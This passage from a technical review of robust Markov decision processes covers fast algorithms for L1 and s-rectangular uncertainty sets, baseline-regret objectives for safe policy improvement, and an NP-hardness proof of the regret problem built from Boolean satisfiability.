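| State 1 to state 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
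| State 2 to state 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| State 3 to state 4 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.375 | 1.8 | 0.27 |
| State 2 to state 4 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0 |

Nature first moves probability from state 1, the best state, to state 2, which lowers the average by 1.0 per unit of cost. Moving it directly to state 4, the worst state, would lower the average by 2.9 at a cost of 3, a rate of 0.97. Once state 1 is empty, nature moves the same probability from state 2 to state 4, at the reduced cost of 1.

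The result is the worst-case average for every budget up to the one required. Sorting all pairs of states takes time on the order of n² log n per state-action pair, and in the authors' tests this basic version was no faster than a good commercial solver. But most pairs are irrelevant. A state can never be a receiver if another state has both a lower value and a lower weight, because nature would always choose the other one. If there are only C different weights, at most C receivers remain, and the time falls to the order of Cn log(Cn). With equal weights, the only receiver is the worst state, and the method reduces to sorting.

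The paper's abstract describes the running time as quasi-linear (linear apart from logarithmic factors), but this holds only when there are few distinct weights. Weights derived from the value function are usually all different. Among the states with values below λ, those with lower values have higher weights, so none of them can be ruled out as a receiver.

### One budget for all the actions in a state

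In an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature in effect sees which action the company has taken before choosing the transition probabilities. In an s-rectangular set it sees the policy but not the action. Ho and colleagues study sets in which the deviations of all the actions in a state share one budget κ:

Σ_a ‖p_a − P̂(·|x,a)‖₁ ≤ κ

The best policy may then have to randomize. Suppose there are three next states with values 10, 5 and 0. Action A leads to the state worth 10 with probability 0.6 and the state worth 0 with probability 0.4, for an average of 6. Action B always leads to the state worth 5. The shared budget is 0.8. If the company always takes A, nature spends the whole budget on A and moves 0.4 of the probability from the best state to the worst, lowering the average to 2. If the company always takes B, nature moves 0.4 from the middle state to the worst, lowering the average to 3. Taking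 A one third of the time and B two thirds of the time guarantees an average of 4, because nature must either divide its budget between the actions or spend part of it on an action that the company may not take.

To find this value, the algorithm exchanges the order of the two players. The objective is linear in the action probabilities and in the transition probabilities, so by the minimax theorem the result is the same if nature moves first and the company then picks the best action. Nature must therefore bring every action down to some level u, and the question is how low a u it can afford. Bisection answers this by repeatedly halving an interval that contains the answer:

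1. Choose a level u halfway between the current bounds.
2. For each action, read off from the homotopy solution the smallest budget that lowers its value to u.
3. Add up these budgets. If the total is at most κ, nature can reach u, so lower the upper bound. Otherwise raise the lower bound.

In the example, reaching u = 3 takes a budget of 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, which is too much. Reaching 4.5 takes only 0.3 and 0.2. The search converges to 4, where each action takes 0.4. Because the required budget is piecewise linear in u, one can instead bisect over the breakpoints to get the exact answer.

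The company's action probabilities follow from the slopes of these curves at the solution. At u = 4, another unit of budget would lower the value of A by 5 and that of B by 2.5, so the company gives B twice the probability of A to make nature gain equally from attacking either. Actions whose estimated value is already below u get probability zero. If nature cannot lower the value of one of the remaining actions any further, the company can take that action with certainty.

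For one state, the homotopy and the bisection together take on the order of n²m log(nm) steps with general weights and nm log(nm) with equal weights. A general linear-programming algorithm may need on the order of (nm)^4.5 steps.

Ho and colleagues describe s-rectangular sets as often less conservative, but with a shared budget this depends on how the actions compare. Suppose the retailer has 1,000 samples of every state-action pair. Each of the four actions in a state then has a separate budget of about 0.22, for a total of 0.89. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all four actions jointly gives a valid shared budget of about 0.78. If the actions are equally good and equally vulnerable, the retailer can randomize among them, and nature can use only about 0.19 on each. If one action is far better than the rest, nature can use the entire 0.78 on it, more than three times its separate budget.

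### Partial policy iteration

Even if each update is fast, value iteration needs many of them when γ is close to 1. In ordinary MDPs, the usual remedy is policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating the current policy and switching to better actions. Evaluation takes less computation than a full update because it does not search for the best action.

Evaluating a policy in a robust MDP means finding its worst-case value by solving an ordinary MDP in which nature is the decision maker. Nature's actions are the transition probabilities in the uncertainty set, and its rewards are the original rewards with the sign reversed. Solving this MDP exactly in every round requires a large linear program, which restricts robust policy iteration to small problems. If it is solved approximately, errors can make the alternation between maximizing and minimizing cycle forever. Early methods from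 1973 and 1994 evaluated policies approximately, and later work questioned whether they converge.

Partial policy iteration, which Ho and colleagues introduced, avoids this by tightening the evaluation as it proceeds. In round k it evaluates the current policy to within ε_k, using any MDP method, and then applies one full robust update to find the next policy. Each tolerance must be smaller than the last by at least a factor γ^c, for some c > 1. A policy may occasionally be worse than its predecessor, but after k further rounds its shortfall from the best worst-case value is at most

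γ^k · [ initial shortfall + 2ε₁ / ((1 − γ^(c−1))(1 − γ)) ]

The method converges at the same rate as value iteration, so the theory doesn't guarantee fewer rounds. In practice, early policies are often poor and a rough evaluation is enough to improve them, so the method needs fewer slow updates. It was the first policy iteration method with a proof of convergence for s-rectangular sets. Policy evaluation for these sets needs a different bisection, because the policy is fixed and nature can no longer concentrate on the best action. The algorithm sets a Lagrange multiplier on the budget, computes how much nature would spend on each action at that value, and adjusts the multiplier until the total is κ.

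The authors tested the components on two problems with γ = 0.995. In the inventory problem, a shop decides how much to order, choosing among hundreds of possible order sizes in the larger versions. In the cart-pole problem, a controller balances a pole on a cart with only two actions. The table gives the time in seconds for 200 full robust updates with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, and with the specialized methods.

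| Problem | Weights | Separate budgets: Gurobi | Separate budgets: homotopy | Shared budget: Gurobi | Shared budget: bisection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, 100 states | equal | 13.96 | 0.02 | 24.67 | 0.06 |
| Inventory, 100 states | unequal | 13.85 | 0.75 | 21.36 | 0.86 |
| Inventory, 500 states | equal | 583.20 | 0.36 | 1,715.94 | 19.65 |
| Inventory, 500 states | unequal | 440.35 | 20.69 | 655.00 | 36.24 |
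| Inventory, 1,000 states | unequal | 4,071.47 | 109.27 | 3,752.21 | 163.32 |
| Cart-pole, 4,000 states | unequal | 19.96 | 2.05 | 21.16 | 2.14 |

With 500 states and separate budgets, the homotopy method was about 1,600 times as fast as Gurobi for equal weights but only 21 times as fast for unequal ones. The unequal weights, which came from the value function, give a tighter set but require much more computation. On cart-pole, the advantage was smaller because the problem has few actions and few possible next states.

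Partial policy iteration reduces the number of updates. On the inventory problem with 1,000 states, unequal weights and separate budgets, value iteration with the fast updates took 394 seconds and partial policy iteration took 7. With a shared budget, the times were 519 and 163 seconds. An older method, robust modified policy iteration, evaluates each policy with a fixed number of value-iteration steps and works only for (s,a)-rectangular sets. It took 14 seconds on the problem that partial policy iteration solved in 7, but with equal weights it was faster, taking 0.23 seconds compared with 0.59. The reported combined speedup from fast updates and partial policy iteration is up to four orders of magnitude.

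### The 2026 algorithms for other distances

The homotopy method relies on the L1 distance being piecewise linear. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, February 2026), by the same researchers, presents a method without this requirement. It works for any s-rectangular set that limits the sum of the actions' deviations, as long as the measure of deviation is convex and zero only at the estimate. Such measures include weighted L1 and squared L2 distances, as well as the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Burg entropy, which compare distributions through the ratios of their probabilities. The method does not cover sets whose constraints tie the actions together in other ways, such as models in which a few hidden factors determine all the transitions.

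The method keeps the bisection over u but solves step 2 directly. For each action, it finds the distribution closest to P̂ whose average value is at most u. This projection does not require the full curve that the homotopy method traces. For the weighted L1 distance, linear-programming duality reduces the projection to maximizing a piecewise-linear function of one variable with at most 2n − 3 corners. The algorithm finds the corners in about n log n steps, since it sorts n lines instead of up to n² pairs of states.

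An ordinary Bellman update of all states takes on the order of n²m steps. Apart from logarithmic terms for numerical accuracy, the robust update takes n²m log n for weighted L1 sets (the previous best was n³m log n), n²m log m for the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Burg entropy, and n³m for weighted L2 sets.

The table compares the method with the homotopy method and three commercial solvers, CPLEX, Gurobi and MOSEK. It shows how many seconds each took to solve the whole problem by value iteration with L1 sets. In the randomly generated problems, each action can lead to about 30% of the states.

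| Problem | New method | Homotopy | Fastest commercial solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 states, 10 actions | 0.32 | 0.11 | 8.76 |
| Random, 50 states, 50 actions | 14.78 | 130.71 | 1,197.84 |
| Random, 100 states, 100 actions | 103.71 | 4,240.86 | 16,941.10 |
| Inventory benchmark | 5.10 | 2.56 | 107.97 |
| Taxi benchmark | 560.31 | 31.23 | 7,869.75 |

The new method was much faster than the commercial solvers in every comparison. On the largest random problem with L2 sets, it took 590 seconds, while the fastest commercial solver took 10,014. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, it took 160 seconds on a problem with 100 states and 10 actions. MOSEK, the only one of the three commercial solvers that supports this measure directly, took 11,914 seconds.

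The comparison with the older homotopy method is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The summary describes the homotopy method as competitive on small instances, but it was faster on all 15 standard benchmarks, including Taxi, where it was 18 times as fast. This is probably because most actions in these benchmarks lead to only a few states, so the homotopy method has few donors to consider. On the random problems with 10 actions, doubling the number of states from 50 to 100 increased the homotopy method's running time about fifteenfold. This is more than its theoretical complexity predicts, so part of the gap there may come from the implementation. The homotopy method might well be the better choice for a retailer whose customers move only between neighbouring states.

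### Exact solution in polynomial time

Value iteration only approaches the solution, and the number of updates grows with the accuracy required. A strongly polynomial algorithm finds the exact solution in a number of arithmetic operations that is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and doesn't depend on how many digits the probabilities and rewards have. Ye proved that such an algorithm exists for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor, but the question stayed open until 2026 for robust MDPs with the usual distance-based sets.

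*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, January 2026) proved that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for (s,a)-rectangular L∞ sets, which limit the largest error in any single probability, again with a fixed discount factor. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, May 2026) extended the result to L1 sets by splitting the problem in two. For any compact set, policy iteration needs only a strongly polynomial number of steps if a separate procedure computes the worst-case value of each policy. For L1 and L∞ sets, policy iteration over nature's choices of transition probabilities can compute that value in strongly polynomial time. The paper also gives hardness results for other Lp distances.

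*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) improved the L1 and L∞ bounds in October and added weighted L1 sets. It also covers Wasserstein sets, which account for how far probability moves between states. For (s,a)-rectangular sets with linear constraints, it constructs a single linear program of polynomial size whose solutions give the robust value and all the optimal stationary policies. These results confirm that the max-min problem for the sets used in safe policy improvement is tractable in the strict sense. However, the bounds assume a fixed γ, and the 2026 proofs do not make the specialized methods above any faster.

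Sometimes a company only needs to check an existing policy, for instance to see whether its worst-case return exceeds the baseline's known return. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) proves that this check takes polynomial time for a deterministic policy and an (s,a)-rectangular set with linear constraints, which includes the L1 sets. The theory is less complete for s-rectangular sets. A convex formulation of the whole problem exists, but Ho and colleagues point out that it relies on exponentially large coefficients and is not yet efficient to solve. The tractability results also do not extend to minimizing regret against the baseline, which is NP-hard even for rectangular sets.

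## Minimizing worst-case regret against the baseline

The 2016 test compares the new policy's return in its worst model with the baseline's return in its best model. Petrik and colleagues propose an objective that evaluates both policies in the same model:

max_π min_{ξ∈Ξ} [ ρ(π,ξ) − ρ(π_B,ξ) ]

The expression in brackets is the improvement over the baseline when both policies run in model ξ. Its negative is the baseline regret, so the solution, π_S, is the policy with the smallest worst-case baseline regret. The value of the objective at π_S is the minimum improvement the company gets across all the models.

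The safety proof takes three lines. If Ξ contains the true model P*, then

ρ(π_S,P*) − ρ(π_B,P*)
≥ min_ξ [ ρ(π_S,ξ) − ρ(π_B,ξ) ]
≥ min_ξ [ ρ(π_B,ξ) − ρ(π_B,ξ) ] = 0

The first inequality holds because P* is one of the models in the minimum. The second holds because π_S maximizes the objective and the baseline is one of the candidates. Since Ξ contains P* with probability at least 1−δ, π_S is safe with at least that probability.

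The company does not need a separate acceptance test, because the baseline is itself a solution whenever no policy guarantees an improvement. The proof does not use rectangularity. Finding π_S is NP-hard, but an exact solution is not required, because any policy whose worst-case improvement is at least zero is safe.

The objective also allows partial changes. In the earlier two-market example, the retailer can adopt the combination that changes only the home market, because it beats the baseline in every model. The max-min policy, which also replaces the baseline abroad, could do as much as 3.6 worse than the baseline.

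### How shared uncertainty cancels

Let d(x) be the new policy's value in state x minus the baseline's, both in model ξ. Suppose both policies take action a in x. They then receive the same reward and face the same next-state distribution, so subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

d(x) = γ Σ_x′ ξ(x′|x,a) d(x′)

The reward drops out, and the transition probabilities matter only if d differs among the next states. Suppose the retailer has 1,000 samples of a shared state-action pair, so nature can move about 11% of the probability. If the values of the next states differ by up to 20, this shift can change either policy's value in x by about 2.1. But if d differs by at most 1 among those states, the same shift can change the difference between the policies by only about 0.1. If d is the same in all of them, the uncertainty at that pair cancels completely. This happened in the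 two-state example, where both policies reached the uncertain second state and behaved identically there.

If the new policy takes action a and the baseline takes a different action b, then

d(x) = r(x,a) − r(x,b) + γ [ Σ_x′ ξ(x′|x,a) v_π(x′) − Σ_x′ ξ(x′|x,b) v_B(x′) ]

Nature can now lower the first sum and raise the second. The gain from changing an action must therefore exceed the errors of both actions, while keeping the baseline's action adds no such error. As a result, the objective tends to keep the baseline where data are scarce, as baseline bootstrapping does, but without a threshold on the number of samples.

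*Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) uses this recursion to bound a policy's loss relative to the best policy in each model. Where the two policies take the same action, the bound counts only the loss carried over from the next states. Where they differ, it subtracts the worst case of the policy's action from the best case of the best policy's action. If every state has only one action, there is only one policy, so the loss must be zero. The bound is then zero, whereas subtracting the policy's worst-case return from its best-case return can give a large number.

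Cancellation is often partial. In an example from Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an attempt fails with unknown probability x, and success leads to a state worth 2. The discount factor is 0.5. Suppose the baseline gives up after a failure, while the new policy spends one step returning to the start and then tries again. The returns are

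baseline: 1 − x
new policy: (1 − x) / (1 − x/4)

If the data place x between 0.2 and 0.8, the baseline returns between 0.2 and 0.8 and the new policy returns between 0.25 and 0.84. The 2016 test rejects the new policy because it compares that policy's lowest return, 0.25, with the baseline's highest, 0.8. When both policies are evaluated in the same model, the improvement is x(1−x)/(4−x), which stays between 0.04 and 0.07, so the regret objective guarantees an improvement of 0.04. The improvement remains slightly uncertain because the new policy may make the uncertain attempt many times, while the baseline makes it only once.

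### When nothing cancels

Under an (s,a)-rectangular set, this advantage disappears if the two policies never choose the same action in any state. Let ξ₁ be the worst model for the new policy and ξ₂ the best model for the baseline. Build a third model that takes the transitions for the new policy's actions from ξ₁ and those for the baseline's actions from ξ₂. No state-action pair appears in both groups, so the two choices never conflict, and a rectangular set contains every such combination. Nature can therefore make the new policy do as badly as possible and the baseline as well as possible in a single model:

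min_ξ [ ρ(π,ξ) − ρ(π_B,ξ) ] = min_ξ ρ(π,ξ) − max_ξ ρ(π_B,ξ)

The 2016 test requires the right-hand side to be positive, so for such a policy the regret objective offers no better guarantee than the test. In Engelen and colleagues' slightly more general version of the result, the split occurs whenever the policies share no *uncertain* state-action pair, even if they share pairs whose transitions are known exactly.

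Suppose the retailer's baseline returns between 7.4 and 11.6 depending on the economy, and a new policy that takes different actions in every state would return 4 more in any economy. The new policy's returns would then range from 11.4 to 15.6. The rectangular set treats the actions as unrelated, so it includes a model in which the economy is weak for the new policy and strong for the baseline. In that model, the new policy returns 11.4 and the baseline returns 11.6, so the worst-case improvement is −0.2. The retailer would therefore reject a policy that it knows is better by 4. To use that knowledge, it would need an uncertainty set that links the actions, and such a set would not be rectangular.

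The regret objective therefore helps most when a good policy changes the baseline in some states and leaves it alone in others.

### Why the best policy may have to randomize

For max-min with an (s,a)-rectangular set, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but this is not true of the regret objective. Petrik and colleagues show this with an undiscounted example with two possible models, ξ₁ and ξ₂.

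In the starting state, action a₂ ends the process with a reward of 2. Action a₁ has an uncertain outcome. In ξ₂ it ends the process with a reward of 1, and in ξ₁ it leads to another state, where the company can collect either 2 or 3. The baseline takes a₁ and then, if it reaches the second state, collects 2. Any sensible new policy would collect 3 there, so policies need to be compared only on what they do in the starting state.

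| | Model ξ₁ | Model ξ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the baseline | 2 | 1 |
| Return of a₁, then collecting 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Return of a₂ | 2 | 2 |
| Improvement from a₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Improvement from a₂ | 0 | 1 |

Neither action alone guarantees an improvement. If the company takes a₁, nature picks ξ₂, where a₁ only equals the baseline. If it takes a₂, nature picks ξ₁, where a₂ only matches the 2 that the baseline earns. But nature must choose one model for both actions. If the company takes a₁ with probability p, its expected improvement is p in ξ₁ and 1 − p in ξ₂. The smaller of these is largest at p = 1/2, so taking each action with equal probability guarantees an expected improvement of 1/2.

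The best deterministic guarantee here is zero, so no multiple of it can match the randomized guarantee. If all the rewards were 1,000 times as large, the mixture would guarantee 500 and every deterministic policy would still guarantee zero. The mixture's guarantee is for the expected return, so a retailer with many customers would come close to it on average. The mixture also carries little risk here, because neither action does worse than the baseline in either model.

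Max-min chooses a₂, whose worst-case return is 2. The baseline's best-case return is also 2, so a₂ fails the strict inequality in the 2016 test and the company keeps the baseline.

### How far the solution can be from the optimum

Let Φ(π) = ρ(π*,P*) − ρ(π,P*) be the amount by which a policy falls short of the true optimum. Petrik and colleagues prove that Φ(π_S) is at most the smaller of Φ(π_B) and

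2γR_max/(1−γ)² · [ Σ_x u_π*(x) e_π*(x) + Σ_x u_πB(x) e_πB(x) ]

The two sums are the average model errors along the paths of the optimal policy and the baseline in the true MDP. The bound Φ(π_B) follows from safety, since a policy that performs at least as well as the baseline is at least as close to optimal performance.

To derive the other limit, write Δ(π,ξ) for the improvement ρ(π,ξ) − ρ(π_B,ξ). Then

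Φ(π_S) = Δ(π*,P*) − Δ(π_S,P*)
≤ Δ(π*,P*) − min_ξ Δ(π_S,ξ)
≤ Δ(π*,P*) − min_ξ Δ(π*,ξ)
≤ [ ρ(π*,P*) − min_ξ ρ(π*,ξ) ] + [ max_ξ ρ(π_B,ξ) − ρ(π_B,P*) ]

The second line holds because Ξ contains P*. The third holds because π_S is optimal, so its worst-case improvement is at least as large as that of π*. The last line allows a different model from Ξ for each policy. Each bracket is then the gap between one policy's true return and its return in another model from Ξ. By the earlier bound, this gap is at most 2γR_max/(1−γ)² times that policy's average error.

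The last step discards the cancellation. In the third line, the loss depends only on how far the optimal policy's improvement can fall below its true value. In the two-state example, that improvement is 1 in both models, so the third line gives a loss of zero and π_S must be optimal. The fourth line gives 20 for the same problem because the uncertainty in the second state no longer cancels.

This explains why the policy from the 2016 test has the same bound even though it can do arbitrarily worse, as in variants of the two-state example. The test's proof compares worst and best cases from the start, so it reaches the same two brackets. The bound does not measure the benefit of evaluating both policies in one model.

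The regret objective does not always produce the better policy. Suppose the baseline returns 0 in one model and 2 in another. Policy A returns 5 in both, while policy B returns 4 in the first and 6 in the second. Max-min selects A, which passes the test. The regret objective selects B because B improves on the baseline by 4 in both models, while A improves on it by only 3 in the second. If the first model is true, A returns 1 more than B.

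Petrik and colleagues describe their bound as stronger than the one for π_sim, the policy that solves the estimated model, because it uses average errors instead of the largest error in the table. But the new bound adds two averages, each multiplied by the same factor as the largest error in the bound for π_sim. If every pair has 1,000 samples, γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, the sum is about 340, twice the bound for π_sim, and neither number is informative. The averages help when the errors are uneven. For example, an untried action that neither policy uses raises the bound for π_sim to 1,520 but does not affect the averages. At realistic sample sizes, Φ(π_B) is the more useful limit.

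Petrik and colleagues also show that the bound is tight. In their example, the baseline returns 1 and the optimal policy returns 1 + 2ε, and they take different actions in the first state. If the data are consistent with the baseline's return being ε higher and the optimal policy's being ε lower, the guaranteed improvement is zero. Keeping the baseline is then a solution, even though its return is the full 2ε below the optimal policy's.

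### Regret against the optimum

Elsewhere in the literature on uncertain MDPs, "regret" usually means something else. Xu and Mannor's *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (2009) considers unknown rewards and measures the gap between the best strategy chosen after the true rewards are revealed and the strategy chosen beforehand. Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2013), in *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, and Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, pursue the same objective with uncertain transitions as well. In the notation used here, it is

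min_π max_{ξ∈Ξ} [ max_π′ ρ(π′,ξ) − ρ(π,ξ) ]

Xu and Mannor measure regret against a policy π′ that can change with the model. Petrik and colleagues point out that their own objective differs in this respect, since it uses a fixed baseline. Regret relative to the optimum is meant to make robust planning less conservative, and it does not protect an existing policy.

The two kinds of regret can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose there are only two policies and two possible models:

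| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the baseline | 5 | 5 |
| Return of the alternative | 4 | 20 |
| Best achievable return | 5 | 20 |

The alternative might return 1 less than the baseline, and any mixture that includes it might also return less, though by a smaller amount. Minimizing baseline regret therefore keeps the baseline. However, the baseline could fall short of the best achievable return by 15, and the alternative by at most 1. Minimizing optimum-relative regret therefore takes the alternative with probability 15/16, which limits the shortfall to 15/16 in both models. This policy is not safe, because it returns 15/16 less than the baseline if model 1 is true.

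A policy whose optimum-relative regret is at most R falls short of the baseline by at most R, because the baseline's return cannot exceed the best achievable return. The reverse does not hold, since a safe policy can be far from the optimum, as the baseline is in model 2.

Song and Marrero use such a limit in a study of treatment for high blood pressure. They look for a set of treatments that a doctor could offer a patient so that any sequence of choices from the set falls short of the best treatment plan by at most a fixed amount, under every plausible forecast of blood pressure and cholesterol. With a limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by health), they could offer alternatives to 93.6% of the roughly 32 million US adults for whom more than one treatment was admissible. They call these recommendations safe, but a recommended plan could be up to 0.03 quality-adjusted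 life-years worse than the patient's current treatment.

Optimum-relative regret is a natural choice when the planner will learn the true model before acting. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, describe a rescue team that trains for a few plans in advance and picks one after inspecting the disaster area. In their experiments, adding a second policy reduced worst-case regret more than any later addition did. Engelen and colleagues found a similar effect on a data-centre cooling problem, where a second policy reduced estimated worst-case regret from 14.3 to 3.9. These figures assume that the system always uses the best prepared policy, and don't account for what it takes to identify that policy.

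Both kinds of regret compare two returns in the same model, which makes them hard to compute even for rectangular sets. Rigter and colleagues break optimum-relative regret into local gaps, one for each action that differs from the optimal one, and present their algorithm as exact for (s,a)-rectangular sets. But the size of a local gap depends on the transitions at later state-action pairs, so the gaps cannot be maximized separately at each pair. Engelen and colleagues have since proved that the rectangular problem is NP-hard.

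### The objective in a single step

The baseline-relative objective is easiest to understand when there is only one decision and no later state. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) study decisions such as whom to enrol in a job training programme. Motivated people may be more likely to enrol and also likely to earn more without training, so records of past participants do not reveal the effect of training, no matter how many there are. Jin and colleagues assume that unrecorded factors change the odds of enrolling by at most a factor of Λ, and derive an interval [τ⁻(x), τ⁺(x)] for the average treatment effect τ(x) among people with recorded characteristics x.

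Let π(x) be the probability that the new policy treats such a person. Its improvement over the baseline for this group is

(π(x) − π_B(x)) · τ(x)

If the new policy treats more people than the baseline, nature sets the effect to τ⁻. If it treats fewer, nature sets it to τ⁺. The best response has three cases:

- If τ⁻ ≥ 0, treat everyone in the group.
- If τ⁺ ≤ 0, treat no one.
- If the interval contains zero in its interior, keep the baseline's decision, because any change in either direction could do harm.

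The objective is cautious because the interval's lower end, τ⁻, is the lowest plausible outcome with treatment minus the highest plausible outcome without it. When the baseline does not treat a group, the new policy treats it only if the worst case with treatment is at least as good as the best case without. Apart from ties, this is the 2016 test applied to each group separately instead of to the whole policy. Treating and not treating are different actions, so their uncertainties do not cancel. The objective improves on the 2016 test because groups for which the policy keeps the baseline's decision no longer affect the comparison.

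Suppose the average outcome in a group is between 3 and 9 with treatment and between 2 and 6 without it. The treatment effect is then between −3 and 7. If the baseline does not treat this group, each of the three objectives leads to a different policy.

| Objective | Probability of treatment | Largest loss against the baseline | Largest loss against the best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case outcome | 1 | 3 | 3 |
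| Lowest baseline regret | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Lowest optimum-relative regret | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Max-min treats everyone because 3 is greater than 2. Minimizing baseline regret treats no one, which rules out any harm relative to current practice but could forgo a benefit of 7. Minimizing optimum-relative regret treats people at random with probability τ⁺/(τ⁺ − τ⁻). If the baseline treated this group, minimizing baseline regret would treat everyone, and the other two answers would stay the same.

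In practice, even moderate uncertainty can lead a policy to keep the baseline for almost everyone. Jin and colleagues analysed data from a US job training study, allowing the policy to require training, forbid it, or let applicants decide for themselves, as they already did. Because the average outcome under self-selection can be estimated without assumptions about confounding, maximizing the worst-case outcome is the same as maximizing the worst-case improvement over self-selection. With Λ = 1, which assumes no unobserved confounding, the policy required training for 93.5% of applicants and forbade it for the rest. With Λ = 1.5, it let 98.5% decide for themselves, and with Λ = 3 or higher, it let more than 99.6% do so. Jin and colleagues calibrated Λ to 4.5 for this study.

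In this one-step problem, the company never needs to randomize unless the baseline already does. The worst-case improvement is proportional to the size of the change in either direction, so the best choice is to make the whole change or none of it. This is no longer true with several steps. In the example with actions a₁ and a₂, the new policy can take the same first action as the baseline and still do better in one model, because it acts differently afterwards. An interval for the effect of switching actions in one state is then not enough to decide what to do there, because the effect depends on the policy's later actions and on how often it reaches each state.

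## Why the regret problem is NP-hard, and how it is approximated

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Petrik and colleagues state this result for two problems. The inner problem takes a fixed policy π and looks for the model in which it does worst relative to the baseline:

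min_{ξ∈Ξ} [ ρ(π,ξ) − ρ(π_B,ξ) ]

The full problem also requires finding the policy π that maximizes this minimum. In a rectangular robust MDP, the inner minimization is easy because the worst distribution can be found separately for each state-action pair. But regret compares two policies in the same model, and a transition that hurts the new policy may hurt the baseline even more, so the worst distribution for one pair can depend on the distributions chosen for all the others.

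### Encoding a formula in the transitions

The proof uses Boolean satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem. The input is a logical formula, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Petrik and colleagues illustrate the idea with

(a or b or not c) and (not a or d or b)

Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true if every clause contains at least one true term. Setting b to true is enough here.

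The construction turns the formula into an inner problem. It creates two states for each of the six places where a variable appears. In each state, nature sets a switch to 0 or 1 by choosing where the process goes next. Setting the two switches to 1 and 0 makes the variable true at that place, and setting them to 0 and 1 makes it false. Each variable also has its own state, where nature sets it to true or false.

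The two policies read these switches in different ways:

- The new policy goes through the clauses. In each one it looks for a term that the switches make true. If it finds one in every clause, it ends with a reward of −1, and otherwise with 0.
- The baseline goes through the variables. If nature declares a true, the baseline checks that the first switch is 1 at both places where a appears. If nature declares a false, it checks the second switches instead. If every variable passes, the baseline ends with a reward of +1, and otherwise with 0. It can skip c and d, which appear only once and so cannot contradict themselves.

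Each place needs two switches because the process has no memory. With only one, the baseline would reach the switch with no record of nature's choice.

Nature sets the switches to minimize the new policy's return minus the baseline's. The lowest possible difference is −1 − 1 = −2, which requires the switches to satisfy every clause and agree with each other. In the example, nature reaches −2 by making b true in both places and setting the other variables consistently.

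The formula "a and not a" cannot be satisfied. To give the new policy its −1, nature must make a true at the first place and false at the second. The baseline then meets a mismatch whatever nature declares, and ends with 0. The difference is −1, and no other setting of the switches is better for nature. An algorithm that solves the inner problem quickly could therefore quickly decide whether any given formula has a solution.

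A conference reviewer of the paper pointed out that the hardness result depends on how the input describes Ξ. If the input listed every possible model, it would be exponentially long, and an algorithm could go through it in time proportional to its length. The result is meaningful when the input describes the uncertainty at each state-action pair separately, as an error function does.

### A gap in the 2016 proof

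The argument above assumes that the same switches affect both policies. To extend it to the full problem, Petrik and colleagues build a single robust MDP with two actions in every state. Action a₁ follows the clause process and a₂ follows the variable process. The baseline always takes a₂, and the best new policy always takes a₁.

This construction fails under an (s,a)-rectangular set. The two policies never use the same state-action pair, so nature can set one group of switches for a₁ and another for a₂. For "a and not a", it can satisfy the clauses with the first group and keep the second group consistent. The difference is then −2 for this formula too, and for any formula in which every clause has at least one term, so it cannot be used to determine satisfiability. The inner problem is easy in this case because it splits into two separate problems, as described earlier.

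The July 2016 preprint and the appendix of the conference version contain the same construction. It would work if nature had to make one choice per state that applied to both actions, but an uncertainty set with that constraint is only s-rectangular, and the paper defines Ξ as (s,a)-rectangular.

A smaller problem comes from the penalty that discourages the new policy from taking a₂, which subtracts 3 from the reward of each a₂ step. In the two-clause example, a baseline run that passes every check takes six steps and returns −18 + 1 = −17, while a run that fails at the first switch takes two steps and returns −6. Since nature chooses transitions to make the baseline's return high, it would now make the check fail. Adding idle steps with the same penalty to the shorter runs would correct this.

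In August 2026, Engelen and colleagues gave a proof for the inner problem that works for (s,a)-rectangular sets. They note that the 2016 proof held only under a restrictive condition on the policies. In the new proof, each switch is in a state with a single action, so both policies must use the same state-action pair, and they take different actions only once the switch's setting is known. The consistency check picks one variable at random instead of checking them all. If the formula has a solution, nature can create a difference of 2 between the policies; otherwise, the difference is at most 2 − 1/n, where n is the number of variables.

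Nature gains nothing by setting a switch to a probability between 0 and 1. No run passes the same switch twice, so the difference between the returns is linear in each switch's probability and is largest at 0 or 1.

The penalty idea from 2016 extends the result to the full problem. Suppose every action that only the baseline takes carries a heavy penalty, and idle steps make the baseline's total penalty the same in every model. A new policy that uses one of these actions does worse in every model where it reaches that action, and no better in the rest. The best new policy therefore goes through the clauses, and finding its guaranteed improvement means solving the hard inner problem.

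Neither proof directly covers the plain L1 set from the first section. A switch that nature can set to any probability corresponds to an estimate of one half for each outcome and an error of e = 1. But this L1 set also lets nature move half the probability to any other state, including one that ends the process. The proof applies if nature may use only next states with positive estimated probability, the restriction that Ho and colleagues used in their experiments.

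### When a process can return to the same uncertain pair

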